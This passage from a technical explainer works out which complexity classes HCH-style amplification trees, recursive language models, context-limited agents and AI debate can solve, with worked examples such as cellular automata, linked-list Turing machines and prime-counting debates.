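PSPACE sets no limit on time, so the tree may still require an enormous amount of work. For a formula with 50 variables, H's strategy produces a tree with 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵. A person who evaluated one leaf per second would need about 36 million years.

Each path from the top to a leaf has only 51 nodes. A machine evaluating the tree can store the formula once rather than at every node on the path. It also needs about 100 bits for the current values of the 50 variables and at most one saved reply per variable. Each further variable doubles the number of leaves but adds only one node to the path. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ leaves, and each path has 101 nodes.

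In practice, programs that solve such formulas skip many branches, so a formula with 50 variables may be easy for them. H could skip some too, for example by not asking about the second value of an ∃ variable when the first already makes the rest of the formula true. But nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work on every formula.

With enough copies of H to work on all the branches at once, the questions would take 50 rounds to reach the leaves and the replies another 50 to return. This works only because H can ask both sub-questions at the same time. If H had to wait for one reply before asking the next question, even unlimited copies would need about 2⁵⁰ rounds.

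Savitch and Stimson prove a general version of this link between parallel time and memory. Their self-copying machines solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves in polynomial memory. Fortune and Wyllie (1978), in *Parallelism in Random Access Machines*, found the same for processors that run in parallel on a shared memory, so the equivalence doesn't depend on arranging the copies in a tree.

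### Why depth sets the class

Within wide limits, the number of people in an HCH tree does not affect its complexity class. A tree of 100 levels has about 10³⁰ nodes if each H asks two questions and about 10¹⁹⁸ if each asks 100, but a machine that evaluates either tree depth-first never has more than 100 runs open at once. If the number of levels is polynomial, both kinds of tree give PSPACE.

Asking more questions per node mainly makes the tree shallower. An H with 1,024 questions could give half to each of two copies, who would divide them again, and after ten levels each copy would have one question. Savitch and Stimson prove that machines that can run only two copies at a time can simulate machines that run any larger fixed number, with a polynomial increase in running time.

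If each H may ask only one question instead of two, the tree is a chain. A chain of polynomial length contains only polynomially many people, so it solves only problems in P. Savitch and Stimson point out that P would equal NP if a machine limited to one copy at a time could always replace one that runs two, with only a polynomial slowdown.

Putting a great many people directly under the top node would not help either, because H could not write out 10¹⁵ questions or read 10¹⁵ replies. With 50 levels between the top and the leaves, no one has to read more than two replies, and every leaf can still affect the final answer. Depth lets people with little time combine this many answers, but it also determines how many unfinished runs a depth-first machine has to store. If the depth were exponential, those runs could fill exponential memory, and the argument that HCH is within PSPACE would no longer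 apply.

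## Unlimited depth with short messages: from PSPACE to EXP

Suppose the tree can have any number of levels. Every node still runs for at most p(n) steps, where n is the length of the original question, and messages are still plain text. HCH then solves exactly the problems in EXP, which is provably more than H can solve alone. Nobody knows whether a tree with polynomially many levels can also solve all of these problems.

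Even with unlimited depth, a tree that returns an answer has at most exponentially many levels. H follows a fixed procedure, so if the same question came up twice on one path down the tree, the recursion would never end. The number of levels therefore can't exceed the number of possible questions, which is less than 2^(p(n)+1) if messages contain at most p(n) binary digits.

### Passing on the whole tape

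The simpler PSPACE proof from the previous section, which comes from *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, uses a tree that is just a chain. It starts from a Turing machine that solves the problem using polynomially many cells. The H at the top writes down the machine's starting situation and asks a copy how the run will end. Every H below receives the original question, the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, and the parts of the tape to the left and right of it. This H then does the following:

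1. Carry out one step of the machine.
2. If the machine has stopped, answer "accept" or "reject", whichever it did.
3. Otherwise, send the new situation to a copy and repeat the copy's reply.

The last copy in the chain sees the machine stop, and the copies above it pass its answer back up unchanged. The proof is by induction on the number of steps the machine has left. With one step left, H finds the answer without help. With k > 1 steps left, H repeats the answer of a copy that was asked about the machine with k − 1 steps left, which is correct by the induction hypothesis. Every optimal M therefore answers correctly.

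The machine may use only polynomially many cells because its tape has to fit in a message. Its running time hardly matters, since the depth is unlimited. For example, a machine with 50 cells that each hold 0 or 1 can run for more than 10¹⁵ steps. The chain would then contain more than 10¹⁵ people, each of whom reads 50 digits and changes at most one.

A chain can't solve problems outside PSPACE, even if each H alters the reply before passing it up. A machine with polynomial memory can follow the chain down, storing only the current question and its depth. At the bottom, it stores the answer. It then starts again from the top, stops one level earlier, and uses the stored answer to work out what that H would reply. Repeating this for every level takes a very long time, but the machine never stores more than one question, one answer, the working of one H and a few counters.

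All this depends on limiting the length of messages based on the length of the original question. Otherwise the tape could grow by one cell at every level, and a long enough chain could simulate any Turing machine that halts. HCH would then solve every decidable problem using only plain text, but the people far down the chain would have to read enormous messages.

### Asking about one cell at a time

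A machine that runs for exponential time may fill exponentially many cells, and no H could read such a tape. In July 2020 Hubinger published a strategy that avoids this problem, with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the proof. Each H asks what a few cells contained one step earlier, instead of passing on the whole tape.

A cellular automaton shows how this works. It is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. In this example, we look at a cell and its two neighbours. If an odd number of the three hold a 1, the cell holds a 1 at the next moment, and otherwise it holds a 0. The row starts with a single 1 in cell 0:

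| Time | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone asks H what cell 0 contains at time 4. H doesn't have the table, so it asks three copies what cells −1, 0 and 1 contained at time 3. They reply 0, 1 and 0. The number of 1s is odd, so H answers 1. Each of the three copies finds its answer by asking three more copies about time 2, and so on. A copy asked about time 0 can answer directly, because the starting row is known.

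This takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 consultations but only 25 different questions: one about time 4, three about time 3, five about time 2, seven about time 1 and nine about time 0. Of the 81 copies at the bottom, 19 receive the same question, about cell 0 at time 0. For a question about time t, the tree has (3^(t+1) − 1)/2 nodes and (t + 1)² different questions. At t = 100, that is about 7.7 × 10⁴⁷ nodes and 10,201 different questions.

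The messages stay short because a question contains only two numbers, the time t and the cell's position x. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, so a question about the row at time 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fits on a page. H can quickly subtract one from the time to write the next questions. The tree that starts at that question has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 levels.

A Turing machine's tape behaves like a cellular automaton if the cell under the head also records the machine's state. Cells away from the head keep their symbols, and the head moves at most one cell per step, so a cell and its two neighbours determine what that cell contains one step later. *Alternation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Massachusetts, represents a machine's whole history in this way, as a table with one row per time step. The notes assume that a machine that accepts ends with its head on the first cell and stays there. The H at the top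 then only needs to ask what the first cell contains at a time by which the machine must have finished. For a problem in EXP, this time is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in n, so it has polynomially many digits and H can write it down.

The time t falls by one at each level, so the recursion ends and every optimal M gives the tree's answer. By induction on t, that answer is correct. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP.

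Hubinger's version counts positions from the machine's head instead of from a fixed end of the tape. H can ask for the state and the symbol under the head after i steps, or for the symbol j cells away from the head. To answer a question about a distant cell, H must first find out which way the head moved in the last step, because the move changes every cell's distance from it. The published strategy has two easily corrected slips. The machine starts on a blank tape instead of one containing the question, and for the cell the head has just left, H returns the old symbol instead of the one the machine wrote there. A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had sketched a version with fixed positions, in which H asks whether cell x holds a certain symbol at time t and whether the head was at x at that time.

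### A game without a turn limit

Another commenter found these proofs less convincing as analogies than Irving and colleagues' original proof for debate, because nobody expects the schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. This objection seems fair, but H can also reach EXP by looking ahead in a game, which is closer to how people solve problems.

Go is in PSPACE when the number of turns has a polynomial limit. Without this limit, a game can last exponentially many turns if the rules allow positions to recur. Yang and colleagues describe the generalized game as EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is in EXP and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in EXP into it.

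H receives a position and a number k, and has to decide whether White can force a win within k moves. If White has already won, H answers yes. If the game has ended in some other way or k is 0, H answers no. Otherwise, H asks a copy about each position reachable in one legal move, with k − 1 in place of k. On White's turn, H answers yes if at least one reply is yes, and on Black's turn, H answers yes if every reply is yes.

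The H at the top can set k to the number of possible positions, N, where a position includes whose turn it is and any move that the rules temporarily forbid. To see why N moves are enough, we can mark the positions that White has already won, then mark those from which White can force a marked position with the next move, and repeat. Every round except the last marks at least one new position, so the marking takes at most N rounds, and White can win from a position marked in round r within r moves. For a 19-by-19 board, N has fewer than 180 digits, so the counter fits easily in a message, although the tree may have more than 10¹⁷² levels.

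### Why the tree solves nothing beyond EXP

The depth-first method that gave the upper bound for shallower trees doesn't help much here. If the tree has exponentially many levels, the paused runs can fill exponential memory. In the automaton example, a question about time 2ᵐ produces more than 3^(2ᵐ) nodes, so visiting them all takes time at least doubly exponential in m.

Most of this work is repetition, which the machine can avoid by memoization. It stores each answer after first computing it and looks the answer up when the question recurs. In the automaton example, it runs H 25 times instead of 121. In general, there are fewer than 2^(p(n)+1) possible questions, and each run of H takes at most p(n) steps. Including the time to search the stored answers, the total time is exponential in a polynomial of n. The tree therefore solves only problems in EXP, and it solves all of them, so its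 class is exactly EXP.

Memoization works because H is deterministic and knows nothing about its place in the tree except what the message contains, so copies of H that receive the same question give the same answer. Likewise, the tree may consult H about cell 0 at time 0 in 19 different places, but M's computation determines only one answer to that question.

The upper bound assumes that the recursion ends. If H relies on M to settle a loop, as in Deutsch's puzzle, this method may never find M's answer. But anyone with a complete table of M's answers could check in exponential time that it is a fixed point, by running H on every question. The table would then be an exponentially long proof of the answer, so such strategies stay within NEXP as long as a deterministic fixed point exists.

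### The alternation theorem

Complexity theorists proved essentially the same result decades before anyone wrote about HCH. In their 1981 paper *Alternation*, which has the same title as the lecture notes, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied the alternating Turing machines that the previous section compared with TQBF. Preliminary versions appeared at a conference in 1976.

Chandra and colleagues describe an alternating machine as a process that starts a separate offspring for each possible next step. When an offspring finishes, it reports acceptance or rejection to its parent. In an existential state, the parent accepts if at least one offspring accepted, and in a universal state it accepts only if all of them did. It then reports to its own parent. Processes communicate only with their parent and offspring, just as nodes do in HCH.

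By the alternation theorem, alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which corresponds to HCH with polynomially many levels. With polynomial memory instead, they solve exactly the problems in EXP, which corresponds to HCH with unlimited depth and short messages. More generally, alternating machines that may use S(n) memory cells, where S(n) is at least log n, solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve in time c^S(n) for some constant c.

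HCH can simulate an alternating machine with polynomial memory because the machine's configuration fits in a message. H asks a copy about each possible next configuration and combines the replies with "or" or "and". Some branches might run forever, so Chandra and colleagues add a counter that stops them. A machine with S(n) cells has at most c^S(n) configurations for some constant c, and counting that high takes only about S(n) digits.

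The simulation in the other direction is less obvious, because H can combine replies in any way it has time to compute, whereas an alternating machine has only "or" and "and". Suppose the machine has to check that H answers a question with a. It first uses "or" to branch into all possible records of H's run, each listing every question H asks and every reply it gets, and accepts if any branch accepts. A branch rejects if H would not have acted as its record shows or would not have ended with the answer a. Otherwise, it branches again with "and", so that each new branch checks one of the replies by the same method and rejects if that reply is wrong. Each record has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough.

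Chandra and colleagues use a smaller version of this method to prove that alternating machines can solve every problem in EXP. To check that a cell contains a certain symbol at time t, their machine guesses four neighbouring symbols at time t − 1, checks that they would produce the claimed symbol, and then branches to verify each one. It needs four because they write the simulated machine's state as a separate symbol on the tape, next to the cell under the head. The version in the lecture notes needs only three.

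Their proof of the upper bound is also close to the one for HCH. An ordinary machine lists every situation the alternating machine could be in and marks them all as undecided. It goes through the list repeatedly, deciding any situation whose outcome follows from those already decided, and stops when nothing changes. There are exponentially many situations and each pass except the last decides at least one, so the procedure takes exponential time.

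Two possible next steps are enough for an alternating machine, because it can split a larger choice into several smaller ones. HCH can therefore reach EXP even if no H asks more than two questions. With only one question each, the tree is a chain. Combining this with the results for limited depth gives:

| Levels | One question per H | Two or more questions per H |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | P | P |
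| Polynomially many | P | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | PSPACE | EXP |

### Language models that call themselves

In 2026 Yang and colleagues proved matching theorems for their self-calling language models. Each call has access only to the text in its own context, while paused contexts stay in outside storage. If each context can hold a constant multiple of S symbols, where S is at least n, and calls can be nested to any depth, these models can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time 2^O(S), meaning 2 to the power of some constant times S. When S is polynomial in n, these problems make up the class EXP.

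One of the two proofs simulates the machine cell by cell. The model calls itself to find the machine's state, its head position or the contents of a cell at time t, and computes each from values at time t − 1. Each context holds the original question and a few numbers whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the machine's running time. Adding one binary digit to the time therefore doubles the length of the computation the model can simulate. The other proof uses the alternation theorem, with a context for each configuration of the alternating machine.

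The original question has to fit in every context that needs it, just as Hubinger's H copies the question into each message. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't reduce the amount of input a call has to read. If the answer is one sentence in a very long document, splitting the reasoning into small calls doesn't help unless some call can find and read the right passage.

For comparison, a model that can't call itself and never deletes anything has to fit all its reasoning in one context. With a context of polynomial length, it can write only polynomially many symbols, so it can solve only problems in P.

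Their theorem also goes further than the HCH result, which allows H to be any polynomial-time algorithm, by showing that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do the work of each call. For a given problem, the size of the network is fixed however long the question is, although the precision of its arithmetic has to increase slowly with the length of the context. This works because each call only reads a few symbols, subtracts one from a number and looks up a rule. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, which they examine only in experiments on logic puzzles and small Go boards.

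The cell-by-cell proof also repeats work. Simulating T steps of a machine can take on the order of 4ᵀ calls, and T may be exponential in S, so the number of calls may be doubly exponential in S. Storing the answers outside the model would reduce the running time to 2^O(S), but the paper's basic model has no such store.

### Constant depth in the two models

Yang and colleagues' models need only a constant depth of two levels to reach PSPACE, because an outer call can start exponentially many inner calls, while H doesn't have time to do so. The outer call doesn't run out of room because the text of each inner call leaves the outer call's context when the inner call starts.

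H can carry out one step and leave the rest to a copy, as in the chain. Both constructions simulate the machine's steps in order and keep only its current tape, but HCH uses extra depth in place of the repetition inside one call in Yang and colleagues' model.

With a constant number of levels and contexts of polynomial length, their models also can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine evaluating them depth-first stores only a constant number of contexts. A model that works in a single context and regularly replaces its notes with a summary also reaches PSPACE. Only deeper recursion could take it beyond PSPACE, assuming that PSPACE and EXP differ.

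### An upper bound for any controller

Real systems built on language models often have a program around the model that writes its prompts, runs tools, checks the results and decides when to start another call. Yang and colleagues prove that a cleverer program does not let the system solve harder problems in the worst case. If no call ever holds more than L symbols, including the questions it sends and the replies it keeps, and L is at least n, the whole system can solve only problems in time 2^O(L), whatever the program does. The result allows any tool that could run in time 2^O(L) with memory proportional to L.

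The proof bounds the time needed to compute the least fixed point by filling in a table of questions and answers. There are at most 2^O(L) strings of up to L symbols, so an ordinary computer can complete the table in time 2^O(L). If the tools are more powerful than the theorem allows, the same bound holds for a computer that can also call those tools.

The theorem assumes that a tool always gives the same reply to the same query. This covers a calculator or another language model without memory or randomness, but not a file that one call can write and another can read. Many real systems have such files. With an unlimited file as its tape, even a model with a short context and no recursive calls could simulate any Turing machine, one cell at a time.

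## Pointers and persistent sub-agents: every decidable problem

Strong HCH lets H use pointers in its messages to reach files of unlimited length, which can hold far more than a model could ever read. If the tree can also have any number of levels, Strong HCH solves exactly the decidable problems, the class R.

Christiano introduced this version, with pointers to data and to earlier copies of H, in another post from 2016, called "Strong HCH".

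### Pointers to data

In its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the nonprofit Ought, which studied how to divide hard questions into short tasks, explains how each kind of pointer could work. H is a worker with 15 minutes per task. Without pointers, such workers could not start sorting a list of a million items, because no message could hold the list.

Ought lets H put parts of a message in square brackets. If H asks a copy for the product of [300] and [5019], the copy sees only a request to multiply #1 by #2. It can open pointer #1 and read the number, or mention #1 in a sub-question without looking at it. The text behind a pointer may contain more pointers, so a book can be a linked list in which each part holds a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. H reads as much as time allows and passes the last pointer on.

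Unopened pointers also make memoization more useful. If H chooses an action without opening #1, the choice doesn't depend on what #1 contains, so one stored action covers every possible value of #1.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a working system built on the same idea. The language model is first given only the length of its prompt, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes a program that cuts the prompt into pieces and calls a model on them. One test asked questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5 could take in only 272,000 tokens, so on its own it scored zero. With the prompt behind a pointer and a smaller model answering the sub-questions, it got 91% right. Unlike H, who must write out every sub-question, the model can write a loop that makes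 many more calls than it could write out one by one.

### Pointers to earlier sub-agents

In weak HCH, a copy is gone once it has replied. If the reply is unclear, H has to start again with a new copy. In strong HCH, H keeps a pointer to the original copy and can ask it a follow-up question.

Ought treats a sub-agent as a series of versions that never change. H starts with @1, a copy that has not yet received a message. When H sends @1 a question, H gets a reply and a pointer, @2, to the same copy after that exchange. A follow-up to @2 returns another reply and @3. H can still ask @2 something else, and the copy will then know nothing about the exchange that led to @3. H can also mention @2 in a message to a different copy, which can then question @2 too.

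Ought uses fixed versions because each worker needs to know what a good answer is. Workers are meant to return whatever most helps the agent that asked. If they could change data that distant parts of the tree rely on, it would be less clear what they should do. Fixed versions also ensure that the same message to the same version always gets the same reply, which is necessary for the proofs.

Nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it later. Ought's workaround is to save the written record of an exchange and give it to another worker, who continues from there. A pointer to a sub-agent is then a pointer to a document. Conversely, a copy that remembers one symbol and a pointer to another such copy can serve as an item in a linked list. Since either kind of pointer can replace the other, the proofs below use only pointers to data.

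Fixed versions don't work when H wants to consult something that cannot go back to an earlier state, such as a conversation with a real user. For such cases, Ought suggests a pointer that H cannot copy and that expires after one message. The reply to that message comes with a new pointer.

### A Turing machine on two linked lists

For strong HCH, Hubinger reuses the chain of copies from the PSPACE proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, but uses pointers to refer to the tape, so the tape no longer has to fit in a message.

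We can cut the tape at the machine's head. A message then contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head, a pointer to everything on the left and a pointer to everything on the right. Each side is a linked list that starts next to the head and runs outwards. An item in the list consists of one symbol and a pointer to the next item. If the machine's rule tells the head to move right, H does the following:

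1. Create an item with the symbol that the machine writes and a pointer to the old left list. This item is the start of the new left list.
2. Open the first item of the right list. Its symbol is now under the head, and its pointer leads to the new right list. If the right list is empty, the head is on a blank cell.
3. Ask a copy about the new situation and repeat its reply.

A move to the left swaps the two lists. If the machine has stopped, H answers "accept" or "reject" without asking anyone.

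As an example, consider a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the last digit and moves left, turning every 1 into a 0, until it finds a 0 or a blank cell. It writes a 1 there and stops. On the number 1011, the lists change like this:

| Steps taken | Left list, nearest first | Under the head | Right list, nearest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | empty |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
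| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The tape now reads 1100. Each move removed one item from the front of one list and added one to the front of the other. If the number had a billion digits, H would still open one pointer and create one item per move.

One-way lists are enough here, since the head only moves to a neighbouring cell. Hubinger and Ought both suggest doubly linked lists, in which every item also points back to the one before it. One-way lists fit better with data that never changes, because H can add an item to the front without changing the rest. In a doubly linked list, H would also have to put a backward pointer into an existing item.

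The H at the top needs about n steps to turn the question into a list. After that, each message contains two symbols and two pointers. Hubinger's H also copies the question into every message, which isn't necessary once the question is on the tape. The proof of correctness uses the same induction on the number of remaining steps as for PSPACE. The proof works for every machine that always halts, however much tape the machine uses, and every problem in R has such a machine. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, even if each H asks only one question.

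Ought sketches the same construction and mentions a second one. Workers with pointers could probably run an interpreter for Scheme, a simple programming language, by each evaluating a small part of a program.

### The upper bound

Hubinger's proof gives only a lower bound, but the matching upper bound has a short proof. Suppose that H is an algorithm and the recursion always ends. A program can simulate the tree node by node, storing everything the pointers refer to in its own memory. Each H asks finitely many questions and no path goes on forever, so the tree has finitely many nodes and the program eventually finishes. Strong HCH therefore solves only decidable problems, and combined with the lower bound, this means its class is exactly R.

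The memoization argument that put weak HCH within EXP no longer applies. It relied on there being only exponentially many possible messages, and with pointers there is no limit on how many different messages H could receive.

### Machines that never halt

Hubinger restricts the proof to machines that are known to halt. If the machine runs forever, so does the chain of copies, and no answer comes back to the top. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the result is undefined. Waiting for an answer can therefore confirm that a machine halts but not that it runs forever, which is the one-sided condition that defines RE.

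M still has to return an answer, and this strategy doesn't determine which one. "Accept" and "reject" are both consistent along the whole chain, just as "yes" and "no" were when H repeated M's answer to the same question.

A small change to the strategy forces the correct answer for machines that never halt. Suppose H reports how many steps the machine has left before it stops. If it has already stopped, H answers 0. Otherwise, H asks a copy about the next situation and adds 1 to the reply, or repeats the reply if it is "never". (Pointers let H handle huge numbers, for example as a list of tally marks to which H adds one.) Suppose M answers 1,000 for a machine that never halts. To match H, M must then answer 999 for the next situation, 998 for the one after, and eventually 0 for a situation in which the machine is still running. But H answers 0 only if the machine has stopped, so M would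 not match H. The same argument rules out any other number, so the only consistent answer is "never".

Every optimal M would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This satisfies the definition of "accesses", which doesn't require M to be computable. No training procedure that runs on a computer could produce such an M, and the corresponding tree never returns an answer. R is thus the limit of what the tree can solve, although the definition, read literally, allows more.

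### Pointers and message size

Yang and colleagues' cell-by-cell simulation helps explain why pointers are so powerful. Besides the question itself, each call needs only O(log T) symbols of text, where T is the machine's running time. For any problem in P, O(log n) symbols are enough, where n is the input length.

So HCH could solve any decidable problem if messages could be long enough. For some decidable problems, the running time T is so large that even log T grows faster than any polynomial, and H could not read messages of that length. With pointers, H reads only a few symbols, and the message can still refer to a tape of any length.

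This depends on counting each pointer as a single symbol, however much data there is to point to. Distinguishing N objects requires addresses of about log₂ N bits, so in a long enough computation H would not have time to read even one address. Suppose instead that H must read every address in full, that addresses have at most p(n) bits, and that each address always refers to the same object. Then there are only exponentially many possible messages, so memoization works again and the class is EXP again.

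No physical computer has unlimited memory for the pointers to refer to, so R can't describe the power of anything people could build. The same is true of a Turing machine, because its tape is endless. The length of the addresses is hardly a practical problem, since 300 bits are more than enough to give every atom in the observable universe its own address.

### Pointers in shallower trees

Pointers also help when the number of levels is limited. Suppose H must run a machine for 2ᵏ steps from a given situation. H asks one copy to run the first half of the steps, and the copy replies with pointers to the resulting tape. H then gives those pointers to a second copy, which runs the other half. The copies divide their halves in the same way until each has a single step to run. A tree with 51 levels can run a machine for 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

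With polynomially many levels, strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP. It can't solve more, because the tree has at most exponentially many nodes, each running in polynomial time, so a program can simulate them all in exponential time. Weak HCH with the same number of levels is limited to PSPACE. It can also use the midpoint of a computation, but only if the machine's whole tape at that moment fits in a message.

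Pointers don't change the class of problems HCH can solve if the number of levels is fixed, or if there are polynomially many levels and each H asks one question. In both cases the tree has only polynomially many nodes, so HCH solves only problems in P.

### Handing the whole problem to one copy

One concern with persistent sub-agents is that H might not break questions into parts. H has a reason to do so when every copy answers once and disappears, but if a copy persists, H could give it the entire question and keep telling it to continue.

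In iterated amplification, this could defeat the purpose of including H. After some rounds of training, M may be more capable than H, who might then only ask M to continue. M learns by imitating what H does with M's help, so M would not learn to break up questions either. The process would then consist of a model that gets extra time to think and trains its successor. That might still work, but one could no longer argue that the result is trustworthy because a person handled each small step.

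The theorem about R doesn't rely on such behaviour. If H is a polynomial-time algorithm, then so is each persistent copy, and H has time to send it only polynomially many messages, so a single copy that consults no other copies can't enable the tree to solve problems outside P. The linked-list proof uses a new copy for every step.

But the linked-list proof does little to ease the concern. Each copy in the chain changes one symbol and leaves the rest to the next copy, so no copy breaks the question into parts that are meaningful on their own. One could instruct H to divide every question, or limit the number of follow-ups, but either rule would remove some of the flexibility that persistent copies were meant to provide. H would also have to judge whether a follow-up clarifies the task or hands all of it over.

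### Agents that see a fixed amount of text

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) found a similar jump in power for AI agents with limited context. In the paper's model, an agent's memory is a graph. Each node has a goal and a response, both chosen from finite lists, and the agent can see only the current node and a fixed number of its neighbours.

The paper first considers agents that work through a tree of sub-tasks. Such an agent can create a sub-task, work on it and return a response to the task above, and each task may have only a limited number of sub-tasks. Viriyasuthee proves that these agents are exactly as powerful as deterministic pushdown automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and a stack where they can add or remove symbols only at the top. Such an automaton can check whether the brackets in a text match, for example, but not whether a text consists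 of some number of As, followed by the same number of Bs and then the same number of Cs.

Viriyasuthee then adds references. The system gives each new node a tag computed from its parent's tag and its own goal, and the agent can ask for the latest response stored under a matching tag. With references, the agents can simulate any Turing machine. The proof again splits the tape at the head. The left part is on the stack of unfinished tasks, and the right part is stored under numbered tags, one for each cell. In Hubinger's chain, both parts are accessed through pointers, and the unfinished copies only pass the answer back up.

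The tags must be able to grow without limit, although the agent never reads them. The paper calls such retrieval stateful, because a tag depends on the path that led to it. If a query depended only on what the agent can currently see, only finitely many queries would be possible, and references would add nothing to the agent's power. According to Viriyasuthee, common systems that retrieve documents for a language model have this limitation.

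Weak HCH, which has no references, is still more powerful than a pushdown automaton. Its messages grow polynomially with the question, and every copy can read the whole question and also receive a time step with thousands of digits, which the proof for EXP needs. In Viriyasuthee's model, nodes hold the same amount of information however long the input is, and the agent reads the input one symbol at a time. Viriyasuthee's storage also differs from Ought's, in which versions never change. Viriyasuthee's agents retrieve the most recent response under a tag, so the same query can return different things at different times.

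References also save work on problems the agent could solve without them. Viriyasuthee considers a computation with N steps in which every step needs the results of all the earlier ones. An agent without references has to recompute those results each time. For N = 30, this takes at least 2²⁹ operations, or about 540 million, although there are only 435 dependencies between the steps. With references, the number of operations grows roughly as N².

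### The classes side by side

The following table combines the results for HCH, all of which assume that the recursion ends. Each H runs in time polynomial in the length of the original question, except in the row with unlimited messages, where H has time to read whatever it receives. Message size includes only visible text, with each pointer counted as one symbol.

| Depth | Calls per node | Message size | Pointers | Class |
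|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Any number H has time for | Polynomial | With or without | P |
| Polynomial | One | Polynomial | With or without | P |
| Polynomial | Two or more | Polynomial | No | PSPACE |
| Polynomial | Two or more | Polynomial | Yes | EXP |
| Unlimited | One | Polynomial | No | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Two or more | The question and O(log n) further symbols | No | P |
| Unlimited | Two or more | Polynomial | No | EXP |
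| Unlimited | One or more | Unlimited | No | R |
| Unlimited | One or more | Polynomial | Yes | R |

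## How debate and related schemes compare

In debate, two AI models argue about a question in front of H, who decides which of them has won. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with polynomially many statements and optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, and HCH with polynomially many levels solves the same problems. Hubinger's revised list nevertheless places weak HCH at EXP and debate lower, at PSPACE, because the two results make different assumptions about depth.

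### The game

Debate is a zero-sum game between two models. Each model receives the question and gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. At the end, H reads everything and picks a winner.

In Irving and colleagues' main example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can add nothing that would change H's mind. The models discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather only if the outcome depends on them. Alice should lose if she switches to Hawaii after Bob names Bali, because she would be giving up on Alaska.

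The debates are for training. Afterwards one can ask a model for its answer and stop there.

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this is true for human judges is an empirical question, but it can be proved if H is a polynomial-time algorithm chosen to suit the problem.

### From P to PSPACE

For a yes-or-no question q, let Alice argue for yes and Bob for no. H has to read their statements, so the statements have polynomial length.

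If neither model speaks, H answers alone and can solve the problems in P.

If Alice makes one statement x, H only has to judge it. Alice has unlimited computing power, so she finds a convincing x whenever there is one. The outcome is therefore yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x), which is the definition of NP.

If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), a condition at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One example is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice proposes a shorter formula, Bob looks for an assignment on which the two formulas disagree, and H evaluates both on that assignment. Alice is guaranteed to win only if her formula is equivalent to the original.

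Each additional statement adds a quantifier, so debates with a fixed number k of statements solve the problems on the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the models can play the game defined by any quantified Boolean formula, so debate can solve any problem in PSPACE.

Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain in a footnote to *Writeup* that a machine can solve any such game by backtracking through the possible moves, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. The transcript is polynomial in length because H reads all of it, so the class is exactly PSPACE.

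### One leaf instead of the whole tree

The formula from the section on limited depth works as a small debate:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z).

Alice first sets x to true, then Bob sets y, and Alice sets z last. If Bob makes y true, she makes z true; otherwise, either value of z works. H then evaluates the expression for the three chosen values and finds it true.

HCH needs 15 nodes for this formula, eight of them leaves, while the debate visits one leaf. With 50 variables, the HCH tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves, while the debate has 50 moves and H still evaluates the expression once.

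The single leaf shows whether the formula is true only if both players chose their moves well. Suppose the formula now starts with ∀x, which makes it false. Bob then sets x and y, and can win by making both false. If he makes x true instead, Alice can always choose a z that makes the expression true, and she wins a debate about a false formula. H sees a true leaf and cannot tell that Bob made a mistake. An HCH tree doesn't depend on anyone finding good moves, because H checks both values of every variable. But the tree is an ideal, and the model M that stands in for it must also be optimal.

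Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

The same method works for counting. HCH counted the primes below 16 by testing every number and adding up the results, and found six. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, four of them below 8. That leaves three from 8 to 15, where there are only two, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then has to divide her three primes, and she claims one from 8 to 11, which is correct, and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second range. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob disputes the second pair. Alice says the prime is 15. H tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

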